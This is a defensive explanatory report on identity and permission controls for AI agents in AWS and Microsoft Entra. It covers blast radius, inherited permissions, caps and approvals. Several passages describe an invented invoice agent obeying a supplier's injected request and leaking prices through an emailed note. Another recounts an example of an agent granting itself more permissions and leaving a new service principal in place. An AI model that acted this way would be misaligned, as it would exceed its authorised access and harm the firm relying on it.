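AWS suggests one role per type of agent, but if the firm runs five copies of the invoice agent, the shared role doesn't distinguish them. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes an AWS preview of verifiable identities that distinguish agents under one role, based on information from the service that runs each agent. The firm could use these identities in its policies and trace an action to a single copy. The preview covers only two AWS services. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS presented IAM for Agents at its annual conference in December. This seems to be the same capability, with a separate identity for every agent and sub-agent.

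Agents that run on an employee's computer are harder to separate from the employee because they usually use the employee's session. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) proposes a partial solution for AWS. Several coding agents already include identifying information, such as a session number, in the settings they pass to any tool they launch. The firm's sign-in system can put that information into the token, and a recent AWS feature can copy it into CloudTrail. An investigator could then see whether the engineer or the agent deleted a storage bucket, and in which session. Steele assumes that agents are generally not malicious and don't try to hide. That's probably reasonable when investigating an accident, but the record depends on the agent's cooperation, so it is weaker evidence if an attacker has taken control of the agent.

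An agent may also need to reach systems outside AWS. According to ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* (2026), AWS released a public preview of a credential broker for this on November 29, 2026. The broker keeps the original credentials and gives the agent only short-lived tokens, which are less useful if stolen. A user approves access once and the broker renews the tokens in the background, so the agent's access can continue long after the user has forgotten approving it.

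### Administrator rights that Entra refuses to agents

Most of these controls depend on someone choosing the right permissions, but Microsoft prevents even administrators from granting a few powerful permissions to agents.

Microsoft Entra doesn't allow agents to hold the roles of Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator, or any custom role. It also blocks some permissions in Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to the directory and to Microsoft's office products. Microsoft explains that many of Entra's strongest rights "assume a human administrator with careful intent". An agent with the same rights could quickly delete users or change security settings on a large scale.

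| Refused to agents | What it gives | Still available to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Global Administrator role | Control of the whole directory | Exchange Administrator role, which manages the firm's email system |
| `User.ReadWrite.All` | Full control of every user account | `User.Read.All`, which reads every user's profile |
| `Application.ReadWrite.All` | Management of every application | `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, which can change applications and add credentials to them |

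The last row suggests that the restrictions are incomplete. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity, and Entra refused 97 of them. Most of the other 944 may be harmless, so the proportion refused is not a good measure of the risk. But Compass classed six of the allowed Graph permissions as dangerous, and in one test an agent's permission was enough to make another account a Global Administrator. Compass also found no restrictions on the roles an agent could have in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, including Owner.

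Semperis found a similar gap with agents' user accounts. It was able to assign them three of the 32 roles that Microsoft marks as privileged, although Microsoft says these accounts can't hold privileged administrator roles. Two of the three roles only let an account read data, while the third, AI Administrator, lets it manage AI features and agents. Some of these gaps may have closed since both companies ran their tests, because the product changes quickly and Microsoft says its list of allowed roles and permissions will evolve.

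The published restrictions also protect the directory rather than the firm's money. They would not stop an administrator from giving the invoice agent permission to release payments in the accounting system, so the firm itself has to decide whether the agent should have that permission.

### When somebody steals the blueprint's credential

In Entra, the blueprint holds the credentials and the agent identities hold most of the permissions, so anyone who steals a blueprint's credential can act as any agent made from it. If the firm had created its invoice agent and a payroll agent from one blueprint, a thief could draft supplier payments as the invoice agent and read salaries as the payroll agent. The log would show each action under the name of an agent that was allowed to take it.

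An attacker may be able to add a new credential to an agent's blueprint instead of stealing the existing one. Compass ran about 460 tests of who could change which part of an agent's setup, and only 60 succeeded, but some of those matter a lot. A blueprint's owner could add a new credential to it, as could anyone with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role. Agents may themselves hold the AI Administrator role, so an agent with it could presumably take over other agents' blueprints.

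The simplest remedy is to avoid stored secrets, as Microsoft recommends, so there is less to steal. Bertram (2026), in *Entra Agent IDs*, also advises a separate blueprint for each trust boundary, so agents should share one only if the firm would accept losing control of all of them together. Under this rule, the invoice and payroll agents should have separate blueprints. Compass adds that firms should protect blueprint owners and the two administrator roles as carefully as other highly privileged accounts.

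A firm that buys an agent has less control. If a software company sells the same agent to many customers, the blueprint and its credential may stay in the seller's directory. If so, anyone who obtains the credential can sign in as the blueprint in the customers' directories too. A customer can check the seller and grant the agent few permissions, but can't replace the credential.

A further problem was that a blueprint could create new agents, and these could inherit its permissions without an administrator approving each one. Compass found that blueprints always had the right to create agents, even when the administration pages didn't show it. Microsoft's documentation for that period said that nobody could revoke this right, and Microsoft limited each blueprint principal to creating 250 agent identities.

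This appears to have changed. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation* (Nair, 2026) reports that Microsoft planned to stop granting the right automatically from November 4, 2026, and to finish the rollout later that month. Administrators would then have to grant it explicitly, and agents that relied on the automatic grant might get permission errors. Bertram, writing the day after the change was due to begin, still describes the right as irrevocable, so a firm should check its own directory. The same update lets employees who aren't administrators register blueprints by default, though an administrator can turn this off.

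### Permissions that an audit can miss

Entra lets agents inherit permissions from a blueprint, so an administrator doesn't have to grant the same permissions to fifty similar agents one by one. An agent inherits a permission only if the blueprint allows agents to inherit it and an administrator has granted it to the blueprint principal.

If *D* is the set of permissions an administrator has granted to the agent directly, *G* the set granted to the blueprint principal, and *I* the set the blueprint allows agents to inherit, the agent's own permission set *A* is:

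*A* = *D* ∪ (*G* ∩ *I*)

Suppose the firm later makes a payment agent from the invoice agent's blueprint. An administrator grants the blueprint principal permission to release payments, and sets the blueprint to pass on everything granted for the accounting system. The payment agent can now release payments, but so can the invoice agent, which has gained a seventh permission. Anyone who looks up only the permissions granted directly to the invoice agent will still find six.

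Some audit tools check only the permissions assigned directly to an agent. Semperis found that the beta version of Microsoft Graph included inherited permissions when describing an agent identity, but the standard version, 1.0, left them out. A tool built on the standard version could therefore report six permissions for an agent that has seven.

For a single agent, the firm can avoid the problem by granting permissions directly and allowing no inheritance. If the firm needs inheritance, it can list which permissions to pass on rather than allowing all of them. Semperis found that such a list also worked for agents acting alone, although Microsoft's documentation mentioned it only for agents acting for users. To see an agent's permissions, including inherited ones, the firm can use a free reporting tool from Compass or request a token for the agent and read the permissions in it.

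### Owners, expiry dates and shutdown

An agent's identity can easily remain after the agent is no longer used. If the firm changes accounting software and stops running the invoice agent, the agent identity and the blueprint's credential will remain until somebody removes them. Nobody will be monitoring them, which makes them more attractive to an intruder.

The number of such identities to keep track of is likely to grow. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that Microsoft's tool for building agents now creates an Entra identity for every new agent, with no way to opt out. In an April 2026 survey by the training organization SANS, which ITPro cites, 76% of organizations reported sharp growth in non-human identities.

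Entra divides this responsibility between a sponsor, who is accountable for the agent and decides whether it still needs its access, and an owner, who looks after the technical side. Microsoft lets owners change authentication settings that sponsors can't, but either can disable or delete the agent. In the invented firm, the head of accounts could be the sponsor and a technician the owner. This division also has a security benefit. Of the changes Compass tested, the only one a sponsor could make was to add other sponsors, so a thief who broke into the head of accounts' login couldn't use the sponsorship to add a credential.

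If a sponsor leaves, Entra passes the role to that person's manager, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. This means someone is always responsible for the agent, though the manager may not know the agent exists.

An expiry date helps because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering the agent. Entra offers access packages, which bundle permissions and grant them for a limited time. The sponsor can ask for an extension; otherwise the access ends. Somebody still has to delete the identity itself. Gerke reports in *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle* that Microsoft is working on automating the management of agent identities from setup to removal. That feature is still in public preview, and Bertram notes that Microsoft doesn't recommend it for production use yet. For now, the firm should probably put a yearly review in somebody's calendar.

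In an emergency, what the firm should disable depends on what has gone wrong. If the invoice agent is misreading invoices, disabling its agent identity stops it and leaves other agents running. If somebody has stolen the blueprint's credential, the firm has to disable the blueprint principal, because otherwise the thief can switch to another agent under the same blueprint. Microsoft warns that none of the blueprint's agents will be able to authenticate afterwards. Tokens that Entra has already issued may still work until they expire.

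AWS checks a role's policies at every request, so an explicit deny added to the agent's role also applies to credentials the agent already has.

### Standards still in progress

The two designs are hard to combine because they represent an agent differently. An Entra agent identity works only in the directory where the firm created it, and Entra does not recognize an AWS role on its own. However, Microsoft has published instructions for connecting agents that run on AWS to Entra, and AWS's new identities follow SPIFFE, an existing specification for identifying software across different systems. The two designs also have much in common because both companies build on OAuth.

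Standards written specifically for agents are less advanced. NIST's project on agent identity still has no finished guide. The IETF is still working on Web Bot Auth, a protocol that lets a website check signed requests to verify which company provides an agent. Biometric Update points out that the protocol doesn't establish whether the user authorized a particular action. A shop could confirm that an order came from a well-known company's agent without knowing whether the customer wanted to buy anything.

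## Blast radius: how permissions bound the damage

The blast radius of a permission set is everything its holder could read, change or destroy with it. The invented firm gave its invoice agent only six permissions so that the agent can do little harm when it guesses badly, has a software fault or reads an invoice written by a thief.

An agent's list of permissions can understate its blast radius. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, defines the term as whatever one mistake or break-in can reach before a system has to make a new access decision. This includes network routes, stored credentials and other services that will act on the agent's behalf. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in AI agents, describes earlier work that represents permissions as a graph and counts every resource the agent can reach through it.

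A more exact definition makes it possible to prove something. Let *P* be a permission set, and let an outcome be any state the firm could end up in, such as "40 suppliers deleted" or "a competitor has our prices". The blast radius *B*(*P*) is the set of outcomes that some sequence of actions could produce, if the holder starts with *P* and has the right to take each action at the moment of taking it. The timing matters because some actions give the holder new rights. If *L*(*o*) is the cost of outcome *o*, the worst-case loss is the cost of the worst outcome in the set:

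*W*(*P*) = max { *L*(*o*) : *o* ∈ *B*(*P*) }

This definition does not depend on how likely an outcome is, so a firm can work out its agent's blast radius without knowing how reliable the agent is.

### What makes a blast radius large

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, including 158 cases of confirmed harm. It describes the impact of the incidents and demonstrated attacks using five factors: the operation, its scope, the agent's reaction, whether the user was aware, and whether the user could recover. An administrator setting permissions can't do much about the agent's reaction, but the other four factors are useful for planning. Speed also matters, because software can repeat a mistake much faster than a person can.

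| Part of the blast radius | With the clerk's 40 permissions | With the agent's six permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Which resources | Supplier records, invoices, payments and more | Supplier records, invoices, orders, receipts and draft payments |
| Which operations | Includes deleting suppliers and releasing payments | Reading, drafting payments and adding notes |
| How fast | As fast as the accounting system answers | The same |
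| How reversible | The firm may never recover money it has sent | The clerk can void a draft, but nobody can undo a leak |
| How long until someone notices | Possibly weeks, if a supplier's bank details change quietly | Probably by the next time the clerk reviews drafts |

For a repeated action, these parts fit together in a simple formula. If the agent acts *r* times a second, *t* seconds pass before somebody stops it, and its permissions cover *n* resources, the number of resources it can damage is:

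*N* = min(*r* × *t*, *n*)

The loss is *N* times the cost of each damaged resource, minus whatever the firm recovers. Narrow permissions mostly reduce *n* and the cost of each action. They don't slow the agent down, but they can shorten *t* if the errors that remain possible are easier to notice, as unwanted drafts are.

The time *t* also runs until the harm stops, which may be after the agent has been stopped. In the smart-home service that *Airlock* (2026) tested, one agent wrote a schedule once and other agents used it to control devices. Cancelling the queued commands after an alert wasn't enough, because work that had not yet run could still produce commands from a bad schedule. Shutting down the whole team of agents protected the lamps but left users without the assistant. Blocking every device command stopped an agent that had never read the schedule. A firm could have a similar problem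 if another program acts on the invoice agent's notes.

### Ten minutes of a faulty loop

If a fault makes the invoice agent repeat an action once per second and someone stops it after ten minutes, the agent will have taken 600 actions.

If the agent has the clerk's rights, it could delete 600 of the firm's 5,000 suppliers, or 12%. If at least 600 payments are waiting, it could instead release 600 of them, worth 1.2 million euros at an average of 2,000 euros each.

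With its own six rights, the agent could create 600 unwanted draft payments, but no money would leave the bank. The clerk would need three hours and twenty minutes to void them, at 20 seconds each.

These figures show what the permissions allow, and a real fault might do much less. A loop running with the clerk's rights could just as easily read the same invoice 600 times. A fault could also run for more than ten minutes before somebody stops it. If it begins at night, an agent with the clerk's rights could delete all 5,000 suppliers in under an hour and a half.

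The six permissions give no extra protection against the disclosure of supplier records, because both versions of the agent could read 600 of them, including bank details, in the ten minutes. The 600 drafts are harmless only if the clerk catches them. If the clerk releases 1% of them by mistake, the firm pays out 12,000 euros it doesn't owe.

### Why another permission cannot lower the worst case

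The central claim about blast radius is that adding a permission never removes a reachable outcome. If *Q* contains every permission in *P*, then:

*B*(*P*) ⊆ *B*(*Q*), and therefore *W*(*P*) ≤ *W*(*Q*)

To prove it, take any outcome that an agent with *P* could reach through some sequence of actions. An agent with *Q* has every right needed for the first action, so it can take that action too. If the action gives or removes a right, it does so for both agents, and the agent that started with *Q* still has at least the rights of the other. The same reasoning applies to each later action, so *B*(*Q*) contains every outcome in *B*(*P*), and its worst outcome is at least as bad.

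Less formally, an agent with seven permissions can do anything it could do with six by never using the seventh.

The worst case may stay the same, for example if the new permission only lets the agent read the canteen menu. The proof also assumes that permissions only allow actions and never forbid them. Some firms forbid anyone who can create a payment from releasing one. Under that rule, giving the clerk the right to create payments would take away the right to release them, and this prohibition, rather than the new permission, could lower the worst case.

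In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proves a related result for agents that delegate to other agents. Each agent's scope is the intersection of its parent's scope and its own role, so scope never grows as the chain gets longer. Each resource also has a damage rating between 0 and 1, which counts against a budget for the whole chain. If the budget is 1 and earlier actions have used 0.6, the next agent can't act on a resource rated above 0.4. The proof holds only if each new agent inherits the amount already used, because otherwise an agent could exceed the limit by delegating to one with a fresh budget.

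### Expected loss can move the other way

The expected loss also takes likelihood into account. For each possible action *a*, let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the agent wrongly takes it and *c*(*a*) the cost if it does. The expected loss is the sum over all the actions:

*E* = Σ *p*(*a*) × *c*(*a*)

A refused action can't do damage, so it adds nothing to the expected loss. Once permitted, it adds some positive amount, so the expected loss usually rises with the size of the permission set. But a new permission can also change the probabilities of other actions, sometimes enough to lower the expected loss overall.

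Suppose the firm had decided that its agent didn't need to read goods receipts. On a typical day, six of the 300 invoices charge for goods that never arrived, at an average of 2,000 euros each. The agent can't tell which six, so it drafts a payment for each. If the clerk misses one in six bad drafts, the firm loses an average of 2,000 euros a day. If the firm then grants the permission and the agent catches five of the six, only one bad draft reaches the clerk, and the expected loss falls to about 333 euros a day. The worst-case loss doesn't fall, and it may rise slightly because the agent can now leak the receipts.

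There isn't much evidence on how often this happens. Jarmak cites a practitioner's account of a year of running agents inside companies, which she acknowledges is a single anecdote. Overly narrow permissions left agents deciding from incomplete information, while broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences. She advises deciding on read and write access separately, so an agent can inspect everything relevant to a decision without being able to change it. This is sensible as long as the firm remembers that read access is also risky, since anything the agent can read may end up in its output.

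A rougher formula treats the whole question as a product of three numbers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts a method that banks use for loan losses, and estimates expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times the blast radius. Here the blast radius is a quantity, such as the number of records or the amount of money within reach. If each step has a probability *h* of doing harm, the probability of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is:

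1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

If the invoice agent mishandles one invoice in 10,000, the probability of at least one error is about 3.0% after one day's 300 invoices, 5.8% after two days' and over 99.9% after a year's 75,000. Under the formula, doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles the risk, although the paper describes the risk as growing faster than the number of steps. The formula also assumes that the steps are independent, but if a bug makes the first draft in a loop wrong, the next 599 probably are too. The paper warns that harmful actions are rare and that attackers adapt, so past records are a poor guide to *h*. Permissions are useful partly because they limit the damage even if the firm's estimate of *h* is badly wrong.

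### Harmless permissions that combine

An administrator who checks permissions one at a time can approve a dangerous combination. The standard example is an agent that can read documents and send email. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they let the agent send a confidential document to a stranger. *ChainCaps* (2026) calls this "permission laundering", because each tool passes its own check but the overall result is unsafe.

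In the notation above, if *P* and *Q* are two permission sets, then:

*B*(*P*) ∪ *B*(*Q*) ⊆ *B*(*P* ∪ *Q*)

An agent can often do more with its permissions combined than with each one separately. Microsoft gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but the agent can match up data across all four and take a series of actions that nobody authorized as a whole. Microsoft therefore advises firms to analyze permissions together as well as role by role.

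The invoice agent's six permissions include such a combination. Suppose the accounting system emails every new note on an invoice to the supplier. A supplier sends an invoice with an extra line asking the agent to list what the firm pays other suppliers for the same item. The agent reads the purchase orders and writes the prices in a note, which the system emails to the supplier. The firm probably intended "add a note" for messages to the clerk, but the automatic emails mean the agent can also use it to send data outside the firm. Keeping the notes internal would prevent this leak without removing any of the agent's permissions.

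Small permission sets are easier to check for such problems. Six permissions form 15 pairs, which somebody could review in an hour or two. The clerk's 40 permissions form 780 pairs. They also form 9,880 groups of three, which matter because some harmful combinations need three permissions.

If an agent needs two permissions that are dangerous together, a firm can restrict how the agent combines them. In Muruaga's system, the administrator lists forbidden combinations, and a checker outside the model records what the agent has done. Once the agent has read a confidential document, the checker blocks it from sending external email for the rest of the session. *ChainCaps* attaches the limits to the data. If one document may go to the internal wiki or internal email, and another may go to internal email or a public website, a summary of both may go only to internal email, the one destination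 they share.

Both methods have drawbacks, and neither gives complete protection. Muruaga's method lowered the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another, and its guarantee covers only combinations that someone has listed. *ChainCaps* can track only the data movements its checker detects, and it relies on accurate descriptions of the tools.

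Those descriptions may be wrong. An agent chooses a tool by reading its description, but the tool's code determines what it can do. *ACaM* (2026) describes a weather tool whose code does something dangerous that its description omits. A firm that lists its agent's abilities from the descriptions would record only that the agent can look up the weather. *ACaM* proposes analyzing the code, first for each tool alone and then for the tools together.

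Permissions can also combine across agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, notes that one agent may influence another by writing something the other reads. If the firm adds a payment agent that reads invoice notes and releases payments marked "checked", the invoice agent can cause a payment by writing that word, although it has no permission to release one. Parisel includes in an agent's exposure the actions of every other agent it can influence, directly or through others. This count is deliberately pessimistic, because the payment agent might do its own checks and ignore a false note. The firm should confirm that it does before relying on those checks.

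### When an agent can edit permissions

Some permissions let an agent obtain others. To find the agent's real blast radius, an administrator can list its current permissions, add every permission it could obtain by using them, and repeat with the enlarged list until there is nothing new to add.

For the invoice agent, the process stops immediately, since reading, drafting and writing notes give it no new rights in the accounting system. Suppose a technician, tired of handling permission errors, grants it a seventh permission, which lets it edit roles. The agent can then give itself any permission in the system. In the ten-minute loop, it could use one action to grant itself the right to release payments and the other 599 to release them. The possible loss is 1,198,000 euros, only 2,000 euros less than if it had held the clerk's rights from the start. An audit would show seven permissions,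 but they no longer limit what the agent can do in that system.

Dern (2025), in *AI Agents*, describes how this might happen without an attacker. In her invented example, a company uses an agent to find savings in its cloud bills. The agent starts with permission to read billing data. Developers like its suggestions and let it shut down idle machines, but they misconfigure the change and also let it edit access policies. When the agent is denied access to some machines and databases, it obtains more permissions, creates a new service principal for the work, and leaves it in place afterwards. Dern wrote the example for a company that sells identity security, but the permissions it depends on exist. Compass Security's test showed a similar escalation in a real directory, where an agent's permission was enough to make another account a Global Administrator.

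An agent can gain more rights indirectly. Jarmak's examples are taking on an administrator's role, finding a stored administrative token, and asking an unrestricted helper service to do the work. She recommends following all these connections rather than stopping at the list of tools. This may be difficult for a large system. Parisel cites an early result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showing that it is hard in general to decide whether somebody could ever acquire a given right, unless the system restricts how rights can change.

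The easiest restriction is to never give an agent permission to edit permissions, create identities or take on other roles. If it must have one of these, the firm can set a permission boundary, a limit on an identity's rights that holds even if someone widens its ordinary permissions. The invoice agent could then grant itself the right to release payments, but the system would still block them. The boundary works only if the agent can't edit it.

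### Harm within the permitted actions

Permissions make some actions impossible, but they can't ensure the agent chooses well among the rest. In the formula for expected loss, withholding a permission sets one term to zero, while the remaining terms still depend on the agent's judgment. The invoice agent could still draft a payment to the wrong supplier without exceeding its permissions.

People who use agents seem to encounter this regularly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners about how they decide what to permit. Some interviewees described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more with them than expected, and 56.1% of survey respondents wanted finer control over permissions or resources. Finer control would help when a permission covers more than the task needs, but it can't block an incorrect draft payment while allowing a correct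 one, because both use the same permission.

Muruaga accepts this limit. His system controls which actions an agent may take and in what combinations, but it doesn't determine whether a permitted action is the right one. It does check whether an action fits the task the user declared at the start. That would catch an agent that switches from matching invoices to summarizing supplier contracts, but not one that misreads an amount.

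A second limit is that permissions work only where the resource, or something in front of it, checks them. If a nightly program copies all the payment records into a shared folder that any principal in the firm can read, the invoice agent could open the copy even though the accounting system would deny its request for the records.

A tool can bypass the checks in much the same way. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a community-maintained list of security risks for AI applications, describes a tool that should read only the current user's documents but connects to the document store through a privileged account. The store checks that account's permissions, so the tool can access everyone's files. Narrowing the agent's own permissions doesn't limit a tool that uses other credentials.

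Microsoft's remedy is for each service to check the caller's rights on every call rather than assume an earlier system has done so. Otherwise, the service with the weakest checks sets the limit for the whole chain. Where a service can't make fine distinctions, Jarmak suggests putting a narrower service in front of it. For example, if an old accounting system offers only "full access" or "none", the firm could write a small program that has full access but accepts only the invoice agent's six kinds of request. The agent would then need credentials only for that program and no direct access to the accounting system. AWS calls this sort of arrangement a "security box", a set of fixed controls outside the agent that every interaction must pass through.

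### Caps on amount and rate

A permission usually allows or denies an action regardless of how many times the agent attempts it. A cap can limit how often the agent uses a permission, or the amount of money involved. In the earlier formula, a cap of *k* actions changes the number of damaged resources to min(*r* × *t*, *n*, *k*).

The firm handles 300 invoices in an eight-hour day, or about six every ten minutes. Invoices don't arrive evenly, so the firm might allow the agent 20 drafts in any ten minutes. The faulty loop would then leave 20 drafts in ten minutes instead of 600, and the clerk could void them in under seven minutes. If the loop ran unnoticed for eight hours, it could create 960 drafts, compared with 28,800 without the cap. The firm could also use a sudden series of refusals as an alarm.

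A cap on the size of each payment catches a different kind of error. If the agent may not draft a payment above 10,000 euros, the system refuses a 2,000-euro invoice misread as 20,000 but still accepts an 800-euro invoice misread as 8,000. A thief who knew the cap could send invoices for 9,000 euros, so the firm might also limit the daily total. The firm pays about 600,000 euros on an ordinary day, so a limit of 750,000 would leave room for busy days but also for quite a lot of fraud. Limits for each supplier, based on what the firm usually buys from it, would be tighter but take more work to maintain.

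The accounting system has to count the agent's actions, since a faulty agent can't be relied on to count its own. It also has to count all copies of the agent together, because five copies with separate limits could create 100 drafts in ten minutes.

Caps can also be one of several layers of limits. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes nested layers that restrict the agent's process, its files, its network access, its rate of requests and finally its budget. Each layer can contain some of what gets through the others. The paper also notes that tighter containment leaves the agent able to do less. If the invoice agent's cap is too low, the agent will stop working at the end of the month, when most of the invoices arrive.

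### Approval for irreversible actions

Approving all 1,500 of the agent's daily actions would take the clerk more than a day, so the firm needs to choose which ones require approval, and reversibility is a sensible basis for that choice. Jarmak cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 sessions in which people worked with coding agents. In 90.5% of the episodes where the agent departed from what the user wanted, the result was wasted effort and lost trust rather than irreversible harm. The analysis excludes errors that nobody noticed, and accounting differs from programming, but it suggests that a firm could reserve approvals for a small part of an agent's work.

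Microsoft recommends extra approval for deleting data, exporting it and changing privileges. Google's Android developer guidance, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, calls for a person to approve every high-impact operation. In the invented firm, the obvious example is releasing a payment, which the clerk already does.

An approval is useful only if the person can see what they are approving. A request to "continue" gives the clerk very little information. Jarmak would show the proposed action, its target, the evidence for it and its likely side effects. For a payment, this means the amount, the supplier, the bank account, and the invoice and receipt that justify it. She also suggests grouping small steps into one meaningful decision, so the clerk doesn't have to review many nearly identical requests.

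Approval works better with just-in-time access, an extra permission that the system grants for one operation and withdraws automatically afterwards. Suppose the firm occasionally wants the agent to merge duplicate supplier records. The agent would ask to merge two named records and, if the clerk approved, receive permission to merge only those two, once. If the agent had a permanent right to merge suppliers and was only instructed to ask first, it could still merge records without approval.

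Circumstances can also change between approval and action. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose order is waiting in a queue when new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. A program that treats the queued order as already approved will still send it. Shajari's design gives each authorization a version number and checks the number again immediately before the order takes effect. In the invented firm, the clerk might approve a payment at ten and learn at noon that the supplier's invoice was forged. The accounting system should check whether the approval still stands when the bank file leaves at five.

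A firm may let an agent delete records because it has backups, yet lose both to a single mistake if the agent's credentials also reach the backups. This has already happened to at least one production database. Jarmak therefore advises that no credential available to an agent should be able to delete or rewrite backups, or shorten how long the firm keeps them. The agent can still have read access to check when the last backup finished.

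### Least agency and least autonomy

Least privilege limits what an agent may do. How much it may do before a person checks its work is a separate choice. Of two agents with the same six permissions, one might match invoices all night without stopping, while the other might pause after every 50 and wait for the clerk to check a sample. If each makes one error per 10,000 invoices, the second has about a 0.5% chance of making an error before its next check, compared with about 3% for an agent that nobody checks until the end of the day.

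OWASP makes this separation when it explains why agents do damage. It names three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. A tool with more functions than the job needs has excessive functionality. OWASP's example of excessive autonomy is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. The user may well have wanted the tool to be able to delete documents, so removing the permission would be the wrong remedy. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition of the list ranks excessive agency third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information.

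In December 2025 OWASP released a separate list of risks for agents, announced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that the list introduces a principle of "least agency", under which an agent should have only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The principle is worded much like least privilege but is harder to apply. An administrator can look up whether an agent has permission to delete suppliers, but has to judge whether it needs to work through 300 invoices without a check, based on how well it has done so far.

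AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* gives a rough scale of four levels, based on a system's agency and how much people oversee it. At the lowest level, a person starts the system and it can't make changes on its own. At the highest, agents start their own activities. The invoice agent would probably be near the top, because the arrival of an invoice starts it and nobody reviews its steps, even though its permissions are very narrow. An office assistant that can send email, delete files and spend money, but asks before each action, would be much lower.

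Parisel uses "least autonomy" for something different. His concern is how far an agent's authority extends across an organization, including through other agents. He measures the distance between two actions by finding the smallest part of the organization that contains both. If that part is *D* levels below the top, the distance is:

*F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*F* is a number between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the data. In his example, one agent can write audit evidence in the compliance department and read legal holds (orders that stop a company from destroying documents) in the legal department. Only the organization as a whole contains both departments, so *D* is 0. With *F* at 1.75, the distance is 0.875. This exceeds the example's limit of 0.5, so the agent fails the test even without influencing any other agent.

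A system satisfies Parisel's rule if it meets three conditions. No agent's reach may exceed the distance limit, someone must have explicitly authorized each significant influence of one agent on another, and no two agents may together perform actions that the firm's policy keeps separate. The last condition would apply if one agent could approve access that another then used, and either could influence the other.

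Each firm chooses its own limits and sensitivity values, and Parisel tests the method only on an invented organization. The distance also ignores what an action does. Reading a supplier record and deleting it have a distance of zero because they concern the same record, so an invoice agent with permission to delete every supplier could pass the distance test. The firm would therefore still need least privilege, and Parisel presents his rule as an addition to it, meant to find risky combinations across agents that a review of one permission at a time may miss. The rule would be more useful to the invented firm once it adds the payment agent, because somebody would then have to decide explicitly whether a note from the invoice agent may influence a payment.

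## Why a person's permission set is the wrong template

The hypothetical firm had to work out what its invoice agent would do before it could settle on six permissions. An administrator could have skipped that work and copied the accounts clerk's 40 permissions, which cover invoice matching, to the agent in under a minute.

A firm might give an invoice-matching agent a copy of a clerk's permission set because the set already exists and somebody presumably approved it. The agent would also run without permission errors, since the clerk matches invoices with the same rights every day. And because the agent seems to do the clerk's job, giving it the clerk's access seems natural.

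*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey in which 27% of respondents said that setting up and maintaining login and credentials for a typical agent took at least four days of engineering work. Baron suggests that this makes inherited permissions a practical shortcut. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says that organizations plan to narrow an agent's access once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes" (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*).

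The copy would give the agent the six permissions it needs and 34 that it doesn't.

### A job is wider than a task

Besides matching invoices, the clerk adds and removes suppliers, corrects their details and pays them. Three of the 34 extra permissions matter most because they let the holder destroy records or move money.

| Extra permission | Why the clerk has it | What the agent could do with it |
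|---|---|---|
| Delete suppliers | To remove companies that have closed | Delete a supplier whose name resembles another's |
| Change supplier bank details | To update an account after checking with the supplier | Enter a thief's account because an invoice asks for it |
| Release payments | To pay invoices that are in order | Pay its own mistaken drafts |

The permissions to change bank details and release payments are most dangerous together. If a thief sends an invoice that asks the firm to update its records, an agent with both permissions could enter the thief's account number, draft the payment and release it before anyone checked. An agent with only the six permissions could at most draft the payment. Many of the other 31 permissions are probably harmless, but the firm would have to check them to be sure.

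Salesforce's *Headless Doesn’t Mean Ungoverned* gives a similar example from customer service. An agent needs to read accounts, contacts and case histories to identify a customer and understand their earlier problems. If an administrator gives it a service representative's permission set, it can also see sales in progress, billing data and internal notes. Salesforce, which sells the customer database, advises firms to design permissions for the agent, "not as a byproduct of a human user's access needs", and to do so for individual fields as well. A customer's payment method may be in the same record as the name the agent is looking up, so even a permission that the person and the agent both need can show the agent too much.

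Salesforce's design makes this advice hard to follow. An outside agent that connects the way Salesforce prescribes runs under a signed-in user's identity and can reach whatever that user can. If the user is a service representative, a firm can't hide billing data from the agent without also hiding it from the representative. Salesforce says another of its products, Agent Fabric, can enforce tighter limits on an agent's tool calls, and a firm that wants to restrict only the agent would probably need something like it.

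Programmers' access tokens can exceed what an agent needs by even more. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with one of its user's older, broad tokens. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but the assistant's needs, unlike the invoice agent's, can change with each request. The user might next ask it to fix some code, which requires write access.

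### Permissions that people never use

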